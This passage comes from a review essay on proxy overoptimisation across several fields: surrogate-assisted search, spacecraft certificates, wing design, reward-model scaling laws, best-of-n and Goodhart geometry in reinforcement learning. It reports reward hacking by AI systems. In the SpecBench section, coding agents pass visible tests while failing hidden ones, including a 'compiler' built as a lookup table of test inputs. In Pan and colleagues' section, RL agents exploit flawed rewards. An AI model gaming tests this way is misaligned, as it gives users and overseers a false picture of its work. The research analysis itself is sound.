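In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) varied both the accuracy of the proxy and the way the search used it. Their artificial proxy compared two candidates using the true function and gave the wrong answer with a probability they set, so an accuracy of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. They tested every combination of six accuracies and three ways of using the proxy in an evolutionary search. They used six standard functions in 10 and 30 dimensions, with 21 runs per combination and up to 2,000 target measurements per run.

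| Strategy | How it uses the proxy | New candidates per target measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | Measures a candidate if the proxy prefers it to its parent, and keeps it only if it is truly better | About 2 at accuracy 0.5 |
| Individual-based | Ranks parents and offspring with the proxy, measures the most promising and may keep others unmeasured | 2 |
| Generation-based | Breeds for 30 generations on the proxy alone, then measures the best candidate | 1,200 |

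The strategies therefore differ greatly in how hard they select on the proxy between checks. Pre-selection improved steadily as the proxy's accuracy rose. With a proxy no better than a coin toss, it did about as well as a search without a proxy, because it measured a random half of its candidates and discarded the bad ones. The individual-based strategy showed little significant improvement above an accuracy of about 0.7, as did the generation-based strategy above about 0.8.

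The best strategy depended on the proxy's accuracy. When the proxy was a coin toss, the generation-based strategy did worst on nearly every function, because the search drifted for 30 generations before each check. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the generation-based strategy for accuracies from 0.57 to 0.99, the individual-based strategy below that range, and pre-selection only for a perfect proxy. Rescaling the results cannot remove this interaction between strategy and accuracy, because the ranking of the strategies reverses as accuracy rises.

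A threshold of 0.57 is surprisingly low for a strategy that relies on the proxy for 30 generations at a time. This is probably partly because the artificial proxy draws a fresh error for every comparison, so its errors tend to cancel out. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, the majority of 31 independent comparisons is right about 87% of the time. A real learned model would give the same wrong answer all 31 times. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also keeps accuracy constant across the whole design space. The search therefore has no false peaks to find. With a real proxy, unchecked search would probably need considerably higher accuracy to be safe.

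### Two objectives under seven searches

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, searched for spacecraft controllers together with certificates, which are functions used to prove how a controller behaves under a stated model. In one task, the certificate guarantees that a spacecraft will dock within a certain number of steps. They ran seven combinations of optimiser and language model with two objectives and two seeds, for a total of 28 runs of up to 560 candidates each. One objective was the cost of a simulated docking, and the other was a cruder stand-in for the guaranteed number of steps. Lower is better in both columns.

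| Objective | Simulated cost of final designs | Guaranteed docking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cost | 0.73 to 1.99 | 205 to 7,224 |
| Stand-in for the guarantee | 1.99 to 3.57 | 56 to 80 in 11 of 14 runs; 146, 208 and 2,896 in the others |

The objective separated the results almost completely. Every design in the first group had a simulated cost at least as low as every design in the second, and 12 of the 14 designs in the second group had a better guarantee than every design in the first. The effect of the search was less consistent. With one language model held fixed, the final cost under four optimisers ranged from 0.81 to 1.99, and the optimiser that performed best on one seed performed worst on the other. However, a large effect of the objective is expected here because the two objectives represent different goals.

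The stand-in was a poor guide for choosing between finished designs. Its rank correlation with the actual guarantee was 0.07 across the 14 final designs and 0.37 across a wider set of 22. Two designs had the same stand-in score of 8,594, but one guaranteed docking within 59 steps and the other within 2,896. Yet optimising the stand-in improved the guarantee in 13 of 14 runs, from starting values of 231 and 477 steps. The correlation could be weak even though optimisation helped, because the search had already selected every finished design for a good stand-in score. A weak correlation among such designs is a reason to measure the target before choosing one, but it is little evidence about whether the search helped.

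Another experiment from the same work comes closer to isolating the objective. It used one simple mutation search with the same 20 starting populations. When the search ranked candidates by simulated cost and reserved half of the surviving places for designs with a valid certificate, the median guarantee was 344 steps. When it ranked them by the guarantee itself, the median was 152. Both versions used the same mutation method and number of candidates, but their rules for keeping certified designs differed slightly.

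Without the reserved places, none of the 10,120 new designs had a valid certificate, compared with 515 when the places were reserved. Jain and colleagues then looked for new certificates for 9,399 controllers from the search without reserved places and found two. Checking the results after the search therefore did not make up for leaving the requirement out of the selection.

A difference in objective can also look like a difference between optimisers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of OpenAI's language models, reached median docking guarantees of 38.5 and 38 steps (lower is better), while the best standard classical method reached 52. But that method chose its certificates by maximising a margin of stability. A classical optimiser that chose certificates for the docking guarantee reached 40, and Jain and colleagues detected no difference between it and either model. Most of the language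 models' apparent advantage in search therefore came from optimising the right objective.

Jain and colleagues varied the budget in a second task, in which one spacecraft pursues another that manoeuvres to escape. The outcome is the guaranteed distance within which the pursuer ends up, so lower is better. These are medians over ten seeds:

| Method | About 530 candidates | About 1,060 | About 2,120 |
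|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 0.0404 | 0.0386 | 0.0385 |
| CMA-ES | 0.0458 | 0.0342 | 0.0294 |
| Grid search | 0.0339 | 0.0388 | 0.0356 |

CMA-ES went from last place to first as the budget grew. Random mutation hardly improved after the first doubling, but its step size shrank on a fixed schedule and was close to zero by the end of the longest runs, so most of its extra budget added little search strength. Grid search got worse when its budget doubled. This was due to a change of grid rather than over-optimisation, because each budget used a different grid and the larger grids did not contain all the points of the smaller ones. When Jain and colleagues refined a single grid instead, its score was the same at every budget.

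The searches in this task optimised the guaranteed distance directly, so the budget comparison cannot show a proxy failing. The guarantee still depends on how accurately it models the spacecraft. The ranking of the best designs changed when Jain and colleagues re-checked them with a more realistic model of how thrusters act between control updates.

### Searching harder on a fixed proxy

*Janus* illustrates how a learned proxy can fail in protein design. The proxy was trained on variants close to the natural form of a green fluorescent protein, then used to guide a search through more distant variants. As the selected proteins moved away from the training examples, their predicted score rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The proxy stayed the same throughout, so these changes came from the progress of the search. The example motivates a method and doesn't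 include a second proxy for comparison.

The method uses language models to write proxies and revises them during the search. It judges each proxy mainly by whether the proxy's top few candidates include the best ones measured so far, and less by its average accuracy. It also requires a real measurement before a candidate can become a parent. On five design tasks, the full method achieved 99% of the final improvement of a system that evolved only the designs, with 59.1% fewer real measurements.

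*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, which gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in a reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see tests of individual features, and a hidden set checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the result and filter the groups. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

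Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores persisted as the search continued. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in the later steps. It grew under two of the three search strategies and stayed flatter under the third, which keeps the version with the best visible score. The worst tenth of runs often got worse with more steps. Once an agent passes all the visible tests, the gap can widen only if the hidden score falls. A late increase is therefore stronger evidence of harm here than in most settings, where the proxy score is still rising.

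Much of the gap is already present in the first version of a program. This initial gap mostly reflects the visible tests and the agent's ability, and only the later increase can be an effect of longer search. Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, but an agent can pass simple tests and fail complicated ones just because its program is unfinished. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

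The choice of strategy had no consistent effect, and its effect depended on the agent as well as on the proxy. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three strategies. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE, a tree search that expands the most promising version, and its largest gap when it kept the version with the best visible score. OpenCode, a third agent, showed the opposite pattern.

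The gap was also larger for longer programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, though program length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the increasing number of ways features can interact. In their data, the long tasks also have fewer visible tests for their size, about one per thousand lines of reference code compared with about ten for the short tasks. Because these tests are the proxy, the growth in the gap is at least partly an effect of the objective.

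Sometimes the amount of search hardly matters because the proxy has no information about the available changes. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared three predictors of whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper: a simple classifier and two slower predictors based on language models. On 198 papers, the classifier's ranking correlated at 0.72 with one slower predictor's and 0.48 with the other's. They then generated about 17 paragraph rewrites per paper and tested whether the classifier gave high scores to the same rewrites as the slower predictors. The average correlations within papers were −0.008 and −0.015.

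If we treat 0.72 as an ordinary correlation, the simple noise model predicts that about half of any gain on the classifier will carry over to the slower predictor. For rewrites, the correlation is near zero, so almost none of the gain should carry over, however many rewrites a search tries. The problem here is the objective. There was also little to gain, because even choosing among five rewrites by a slower predictor's own score raised that score by less than two points out of 100 more than choosing at random. Rounding errors in the original calculations obscured the small score changes, but the correlation stayed near zero when Yang and Wang repeated the calculations at full precision.

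### Why learned models are optimistic where searches go

The WingBench study by Yang and colleagues gives a specific reason why learned models predict scores that are too high. Their proxy for aircraft wings was trained only on simulations that finished successfully, so it could not learn that a region of unusual shapes was unreliable. It extended the trends it had learned into those regions and often predicted excellent scores there. A search for high predictions therefore favours the designs that the training data left out.

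Of the 6,629 simulation requests in the study, 4,009 returned no score. Training separate models to predict these failures did not solve the problem. On the original data, the models distinguished successes from failures moderately well, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. On designs that the optimisers proposed, the AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, so some models did worse than chance. Like the proxy, they were trained on ordinary wings and then applied to unusual ones.

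One low-load run shows how predictions can be too optimistic when an AI agent runs the search. The agent first chose a strongly swept wing with a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 20.6, but the simulation failed. Its second wing had a predicted ratio of 18.3 and a simulated ratio of 16.0. The third had a higher predicted ratio, 19.1, but a lower simulated ratio, 15.7.

Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of CMA-ES that used the same learned proxy and the full budget of predictions and simulations. The table shows the results for ten seeds at a medium load.

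| How the search used simulation results | Valid final designs | Average lift-to-drag ratio of valid designs | Simulations that returned a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 of 10 | 33.2 | 26% |
| To choose from a fixed list of 64 designs | 4 of 10 | 33.2 | 27% |
| To choose designs and steer new proposals | 10 of 10 | 33.0 | 77% |

Re-ranking a fixed list did not help, probably because the designs on it shared the same faults. The number of valid designs more than doubled when simulation results could change what the search proposed next. However, the third version also interleaved predictions with simulations, while the other two made all their predictions before any simulations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrected score.

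The harm attributed to the uncorrected proxy depends on how failed designs are counted. Among valid designs, the uncorrected searches were slightly better. If a failed design counts as zero, their average falls to about 13, compared with 33 for the third version. However, some of these failures may reflect the limits of the simulator rather than bad wings. Of 1,913 shapes for which the standard procedure had failed to build a simulation mesh, 605 got an acceptable mesh under different settings.

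The method of generating candidates also mattered, and the best one changed with the task even though the proxy and the budget stayed the same. At low load, differential evolution produced valid designs in all ten runs, compared with six for CMA-ES given the same feedback. At medium and high load, both methods succeeded every time, but CMA-ES found better wings.

### Changing the objective

Tang looked for the largest three-dimensional body that can pass through a corridor with two turns, using coarse and fine versions of one simulation. The program divides a block into small cubes and counts those that stay inside the corridor throughout a given movement. A CMA-ES search with 38,336 evaluations on a coarse grid improved the volume by 0.0138. On a grid twice as fine, the gain was only 0.0033, so about three quarters of the coarse-grid gain came from details that existed only on that grid.

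In the second search, Tang re-scored the best 8 of every 32 candidates on the finer grid and used that ranking to guide the search. The resulting body scored 0.0069 lower on the finer grid than on the coarse one, compared with 0.0113 lower for the first search. The drop was 39% smaller, but still about nine times as large as for the movement the first search had started from. Tang also started the second search from the first one's result and used a smaller population and smaller steps, so the re-ranking may not account for the whole reduction.

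Two runs of a gradient method allow a closer comparison of objectives. The first optimised on the coarse grid and gained 0.0040, of which 13% remained on a grid twice as fine. The second optimised on the finer grid and gained 0.0085, of which 65% remained when Tang halved the spacing again. The body from the second run scored 0.0098 worse on the coarse grid than its starting body, so anyone using that grid would have rejected the best design. These were single runs of different lengths, but the CMA-ES work also showed a large difference in the same direction.

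A small technical choice in the objective, how much to smooth it, could even reverse its correlation with the target. Gradient methods need a smooth score, so Tang's program counted cubes near the corridor wall as partly inside. With heavy smoothing, 43% of the body's cubes counted only partly. The score then rewarded clearance from the walls, so more search made the body smaller, and the score's rank correlation with the real volume along the path of a search was −0.94. With light smoothing, the correlation was at least 0.93.

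The program checked the body at a series of positions, and in another run the optimiser stretched the spacing between them by about 30%. With fewer effective checks, the volume seemed to be 1.890, but a proper check gave 1.841. Tang then repaired the objective, without weakening the search, by having the program recalculate the positions every 25 iterations, which kept the discrepancy below 0.0001.

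In *Graph-Based Design of Soft Grippers with Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Farinha, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of objectives. They evolved flexible robot fingers to hold four kinds of object (large or small, rigid or soft). Four runs used one kind each, three used two kinds, and one used all four. The researchers then moved the objects by up to 10 mm and tried two new shapes, a concave column and a piece resembling coral.

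The designs evolved for one kind of object were the best at their own task but did much worse when the object moved or changed. Designs evolved for two kinds did not depend on the object's exact position in this way, and those evolved for all four did reasonably well on everything. The wider objective probably helped, because a design that exploits one exact position gains little when it must also hold other objects in other positions.

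The comparison has two weaknesses besides the lack of repeated runs. First, adding objectives also weakens selection, because the algorithm protects every design that no other design matches or beats on all objectives. With one objective, that is normally a single design, but the run with four objectives ended with 89 protected designs. Second, in the test on new shapes, Farinha and colleagues took the best performer from each set, but the runs with one objective supplied one design each, while the others supplied 20 or more. If performance within a set follows a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the set's mean, so the larger sets had an advantage. The position test avoids this second problem because it compares whole groups.

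Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, show that a comparison of objectives can be badly misleading with too few seeds. Their system used language models to write programs that solve logic puzzles by finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. They measured each program by its reach, the largest number of variables at which it solved more than half of 100 test puzzles within a set budget. Every search began from the same program, which had a reach of 453.

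| Objective | Reach after 56 new programs | Final reach |
|---|---|---|
| Expert formula, run 1 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Expert formula, run 2 | 640 | 640 |
| Weighted vote of many objectives | 905 | 1,280 |
| The same vote without a supervising agent | 905 | 905 |
| One formula written by a language model | 905 | 905 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 453 | 453 |
| Average-log score, runs 1 and 2 | 453 and 453 | 453 and 453 |

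The two runs with the expert formula used the same settings but ended at 2,560 and 640. Puzzle sizes rise in steps of about 41%, so these runs ended four steps apart, in a table that spans only five. The vote's only run in this comparison ended between them, so whether the expert formula ranks above or below the vote depends on which of its runs is counted. The table therefore does not establish which objective is better.

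The failures at the bottom are easier to interpret. The starting program could already solve most puzzles with 453 variables, so a score based on puzzles with 320 variables had little room to improve. Both runs with the average-log score also stayed at the starting value, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single run.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the expert formula, which predicts a program's performance on large puzzles by fitting curves to its results on smaller ones. In an archive of 414 programs, the formula ranked one program second because its small-scale results followed a neat curve, although its tests had stopped at 320 variables. A program that had reached 1,810 variables in tests ranked sixth. The weighted vote moved the second-ranked program down to 172nd. Not every search exploits such a flaw, however. The first run with the expert formula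 produced the fastest program that they tested on 2,560 variables.

### Which comparisons isolate a factor

Hanawa and colleagues isolated the accuracy of the proxy, because they changed one number and repeated each run 21 times. The comparison by Jain and colleagues of simulated cost with the guarantee comes close, with 20 seeds and one search method. The protein example and the later steps of the coding agents isolate the progress of a search on a fixed proxy, but neither shows what a better proxy would have done at the same stage. In the other comparisons, something else changed as well:

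| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Hanawa and colleagues, three strategies | Reliance on the proxy | Whether unmeasured candidates could survive |
| Jain and colleagues, larger budgets | Search strength | Step-size schedule for mutation, position of the grid points |
| Zhao and colleagues, three strategies | Search algorithm | Which version of the program the search returned |
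| Yang and colleagues, three versions of CMA-ES | Use of real feedback | Timing of the proxy evaluations |
| Tang, CMA-ES with re-ranking | Grid resolution | Starting point, population and step size |
| Farinha and colleagues, one to four objectives | Breadth of the objective | Strength of selection, number of designs tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed and combined objectives | Objective | Luck, with only one or two runs each |

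Some of these problems could be fixed without running new searches. Farinha and colleagues could test the average design from each set, rather than the best one, on the new shapes. Zhao and colleagues could plot the hidden score at each step alongside the gap, which would distinguish programs whose hidden score fell from programs that only improved faster on the visible tests. But the puzzle study would need more runs to separate the effect of the objective from luck, because two runs of the same objective differed almost as much as the best and worst objectives did.

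## Results from reward models and reinforcement learning

Experiments on language models can include far more runs than most engineering studies. One model writes the answers and another scores them for the search. A third can supply the target, which lets researchers score millions of answers without a laboratory or an airflow simulation, but the target is then also a learned model.

A reward model is a language model adapted to give an answer a single score. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training adjusts the model until it usually scores the preferred answer higher.

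Best-of-n against a reward model is black-box optimisation in the strict sense, because it uses only the scores. Reinforcement learning also gets only scores from the reward model, but it uses the gradient of the language model's own probabilities to change the model that produces the candidates. Training can therefore make an extremely rare answer common and, as Wahi points out, carry it over to other prompts, while best-of-n can only choose among answers the original model produced.

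### Two fitted curves

Most work in this area follows a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their target was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout.

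Let d be the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The gain in the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

A larger α increases the gain from gentle search, and a larger β makes the peak come earlier. The objective determines α and β, while the budget affects only d, which is how far along the curve a search gets.

| What changed | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
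|---|---|---|
| Size of the reward model | α and β both changed smoothly | β changed, and one α fitted every size |
| Number of training comparisons | More data gave a higher target and less decline, but α and β changed irregularly | The same |
| Size of the language model (1.2 or 6 billion parameters) | The larger model gained less, but peaked at almost the same divergence | The same |
| Penalty on divergence | Not applicable | No measurable change in the target reached at a given divergence |

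Under both methods, β fell as the reward model grew. In the formula for best-of-n, the target peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and the gain returns to zero at twice that d. If the peak is at 100 draws, the gain returns to zero at about 5 million, because doubling d quadruples the divergence. A better reward model with the same α and half the β would reach its peak at those same 5 million draws, with twice the maximum gain of the first. This extrapolates far beyond the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues tested, but in their formula the quality of the reward model and the amount of search interact strongly.

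The penalty on divergence acted like early stopping, ending movement along the curve sooner but not leading to a better curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n depends on how one measures search strength. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the target and to damage it. The methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first and later reached a higher peak. Divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods.

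For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues ran a full factorial experiment on reward-model size, data size and number of draws. They published the curves but did not divide the variance among the factors. They also suggested, with weak evidence, that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and data. Wen and colleagues later found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different results after optimisation. The findings do not strictly conflict, because accuracy and validation loss are different measures, but neither supports using a single validation figure to describe an objective.

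### How many comparisons a strong search needs

The irregular effect of data remained unexplained until 2026, when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias addressed it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the target scores of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain on the target cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

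where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that an answer is relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this limit is the usual cap on what selection can gain at a given divergence. The other term comes from the number of suitable answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a search can do no better than the best of those 2pM.

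The smaller term sets the limit. When K is smaller, a stronger search can help but more data cannot raise the limit, and when the data term is smaller, the reverse holds. The limit rises very slowly with data. If every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data term's limit by only 37%. Real reward models generalise to answers they have never seen, which the model here represents only crudely, through p.

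Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by training reward models of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and running best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. They recorded the highest average target each reward model reached at any number of draws. With the smallest reward model and clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, only slightly above the 0.990 for a line in log M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer at the two larger sizes. The pattern also held for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and more loosely when random noise changed a third of the labels.

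These results use the peak for each reward model, so they show the benefit of better data when the number of draws is right. They do not show the protection that better data give a team that draws too many. Finding the peak also requires access to the target.

### More than one shape of curve

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the target can change as best-of-n and similar methods optimise the proxy more strongly. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking".

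One of their examples shows that the best number of draws depends on where the proxy's errors begin. Let u be an answer's proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. The expected true reward is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 and 0.32 with 80. If the exponent is 99 instead of 12, the proxy misranks answers only above the 99th percentile, and the best number of draws rises to about 100.

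Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy percentile is between 80 and 95 or above 99.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.15 with one draw, 0.49 with 10, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds when the true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, turns at most once. A team that doesn't know whether this is the case can't be sure that the expected true reward will keep falling once it starts to fall.

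The experiment crossed four amounts of training data (10,000 to 80,000 comparisons) with clean labels and labels that were 25% wrong. It used four reward models for each combination and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Rise-and-fall curves were more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. With some reward models, the target fell from the first extra draw. Late rises appeared with noisy labels at two of the data sizes, but estimates at very large numbers of draws call for caution. Like the 2022 study, this one reports curves and does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

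Other recent studies hold the search fixed and change the reward model. *APLOT* (2025) introduces a new way to train reward models and reports that the gold score kept rising across the tested range of best-of-n. *GRAM-R²* (2025) used several existing reward models in reinforcement learning, and the target began to fall early while the proxy scores kept rising. The paper's own reward model reduced the problem. Both papers were testing their own methods, and the gold score in *APLOT* may still peak beyond the tested range. However, they show that changing the objective can prevent or delay a decline at a given search strength.

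*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tests combinations of reward models, starting language models and numbers of samples on four datasets. It reports that best-of-n consistently led to reward hacking at large sample counts. A more pessimistic selection method avoided this but often failed to explore high-reward answers.

### Can a gold model stand in for people?

The main objection to these experiments is that the gold model may make the same errors as the proxy. If both give overly high scores to long, confident answers, a search that produces more of them will raise both scores, and the results will show an improvement that people would not see.

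The usual precaution is to make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But the difference in size does not make the two models' errors independent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a reward learned from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots. A gold model is such a judge, so a proxy trained on its labels inherits its blind spots too.

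Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model hide failures, so they make optimisation look safer than it is. Errors that only the gold model makes can have the opposite effect. If it gives low scores to good but unusual answers, part of a measured decline comes from its scoring errors rather than from worse answers.

Comparing several proxies against one gold model removes some of this bias, but only if all the proxies share the gold model's errors to the same degree. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all their proxies on the same architecture. A larger proxy may share more of the gold model's errors, and so look more robust than it would to human judges. This could partly explain the fall in β with proxy size. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

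Another check is to change the judge. Shang and colleagues, who trained several language models on several reward models, repeated their experiment with a second gold model and with a GPT model as the judge. This guards against errors peculiar to one judge, but not against a weakness that all the judges share. Questions with known answers allow a stronger check, because correctness can be the target. Three of the four datasets in *Best-of-Tails* consist of such questions. These datasets do not cover qualities such as tone or tact, which are a large part of what reward models are used to assess.

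*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and others in which people judged summaries from an over-optimised model to be worse. This is some evidence that the decline is real, but it does not support the particular values of α and β. Checking those would require human ratings at several search strengths for several reward models. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% power would require about 1,600 independent ratings at each of the two points compared, which explains why researchers use gold models.

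### Capable agents and hand-written rewards

Pan and colleagues avoided the problem by writing both the proxy and the target as formulas. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on them, varying the networks' size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Target as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
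| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
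| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces financial cost | Fall without an abrupt shift |

Pan and colleagues found no proxy that failed at every network size. Four failed only past a threshold, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. With average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disturbance to the traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

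The two COVID rewards are the clearest sign of an interaction between the proxy and the strength of the search, because they shared a task and a target. Larger networks lowered the target score when the proxy left out political cost, but not when it underweighted health. The insulin result depends more on the choice of target. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their target is the patient's expected cost, but a doctor might well have chosen the proxy, health risk, as the target.

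Network size is also an imperfect measure of search strength. The Atari reward that underweighted smooth movement looked harmless as the network grew, but longer training on it first raised the target and then lowered it. In two other tests, Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control and the COVID agent more testing data. In both, the target fell while the proxy score stayed about the same, as happens with some searches in comparisons matched on the proxy. These agents were more capable, but they did not select harder on the proxy in the sense of reaching higher scores.

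### How far apart the rewards are

Nine proxies are too few to show how often such failures occur. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues used environments small enough to solve by computer, such as grids and random networks of states. For each environment they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, set by how much randomness the policy had to keep.

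The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure counts drops of any size and depends on the sample, which included proxies very close to the true reward. Still, it shows that an imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline, even under strong optimisation.

They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. The distance between two rewards is the angle between their directions, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along it. If the angle between the proxy and the target is below 90°, the target rises until the optimiser reaches the first face. Whether it keeps rising after that depends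 on the face.

Suppose the proxy points 60° away from the target. If a face turns the optimiser a further 60° away, it moves at 120° to the target, and each unit of movement adds 0.5 to the proxy and takes 0.5 from the target. If the face turns it 60° the other way, it moves in the target's direction, and each unit adds 0.5 to the proxy and 1 to the target. The proxy and its angle to the target are the same in both cases, and only the environment differs.

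This helps explain why distance alone predicted so little. In a separate set of 1,000 random environments, more distant proxies caused larger drops and earlier peaks, but a straight-line fit on distance had an R² of only 0.08 for the size of the drop and 0.12 for where the peak occurred. The number of states had no significant effect on the size of the drop. How far ahead the agent looked, how many rewards were zero and how predictable the environment was each explained about 1% of the variation in drop size.

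Distance therefore leaves more than 90% of the variation in the size of the drop unexplained. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from how a particular proxy error interacts with the faces of a particular environment, which none of the single measurements captures. Some may come from the method, because many cases have no drop and a straight line fits such data poorly. The figures also cannot show whether distance matters more than optimisation pressure, because each drop is a summary over all the levels of pressure.

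Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry to derive a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and target, the optimiser stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement becomes so small that some target within that angle could start to fall. In their tests, the rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when any target within the angle could fall, even though most would still be rising.
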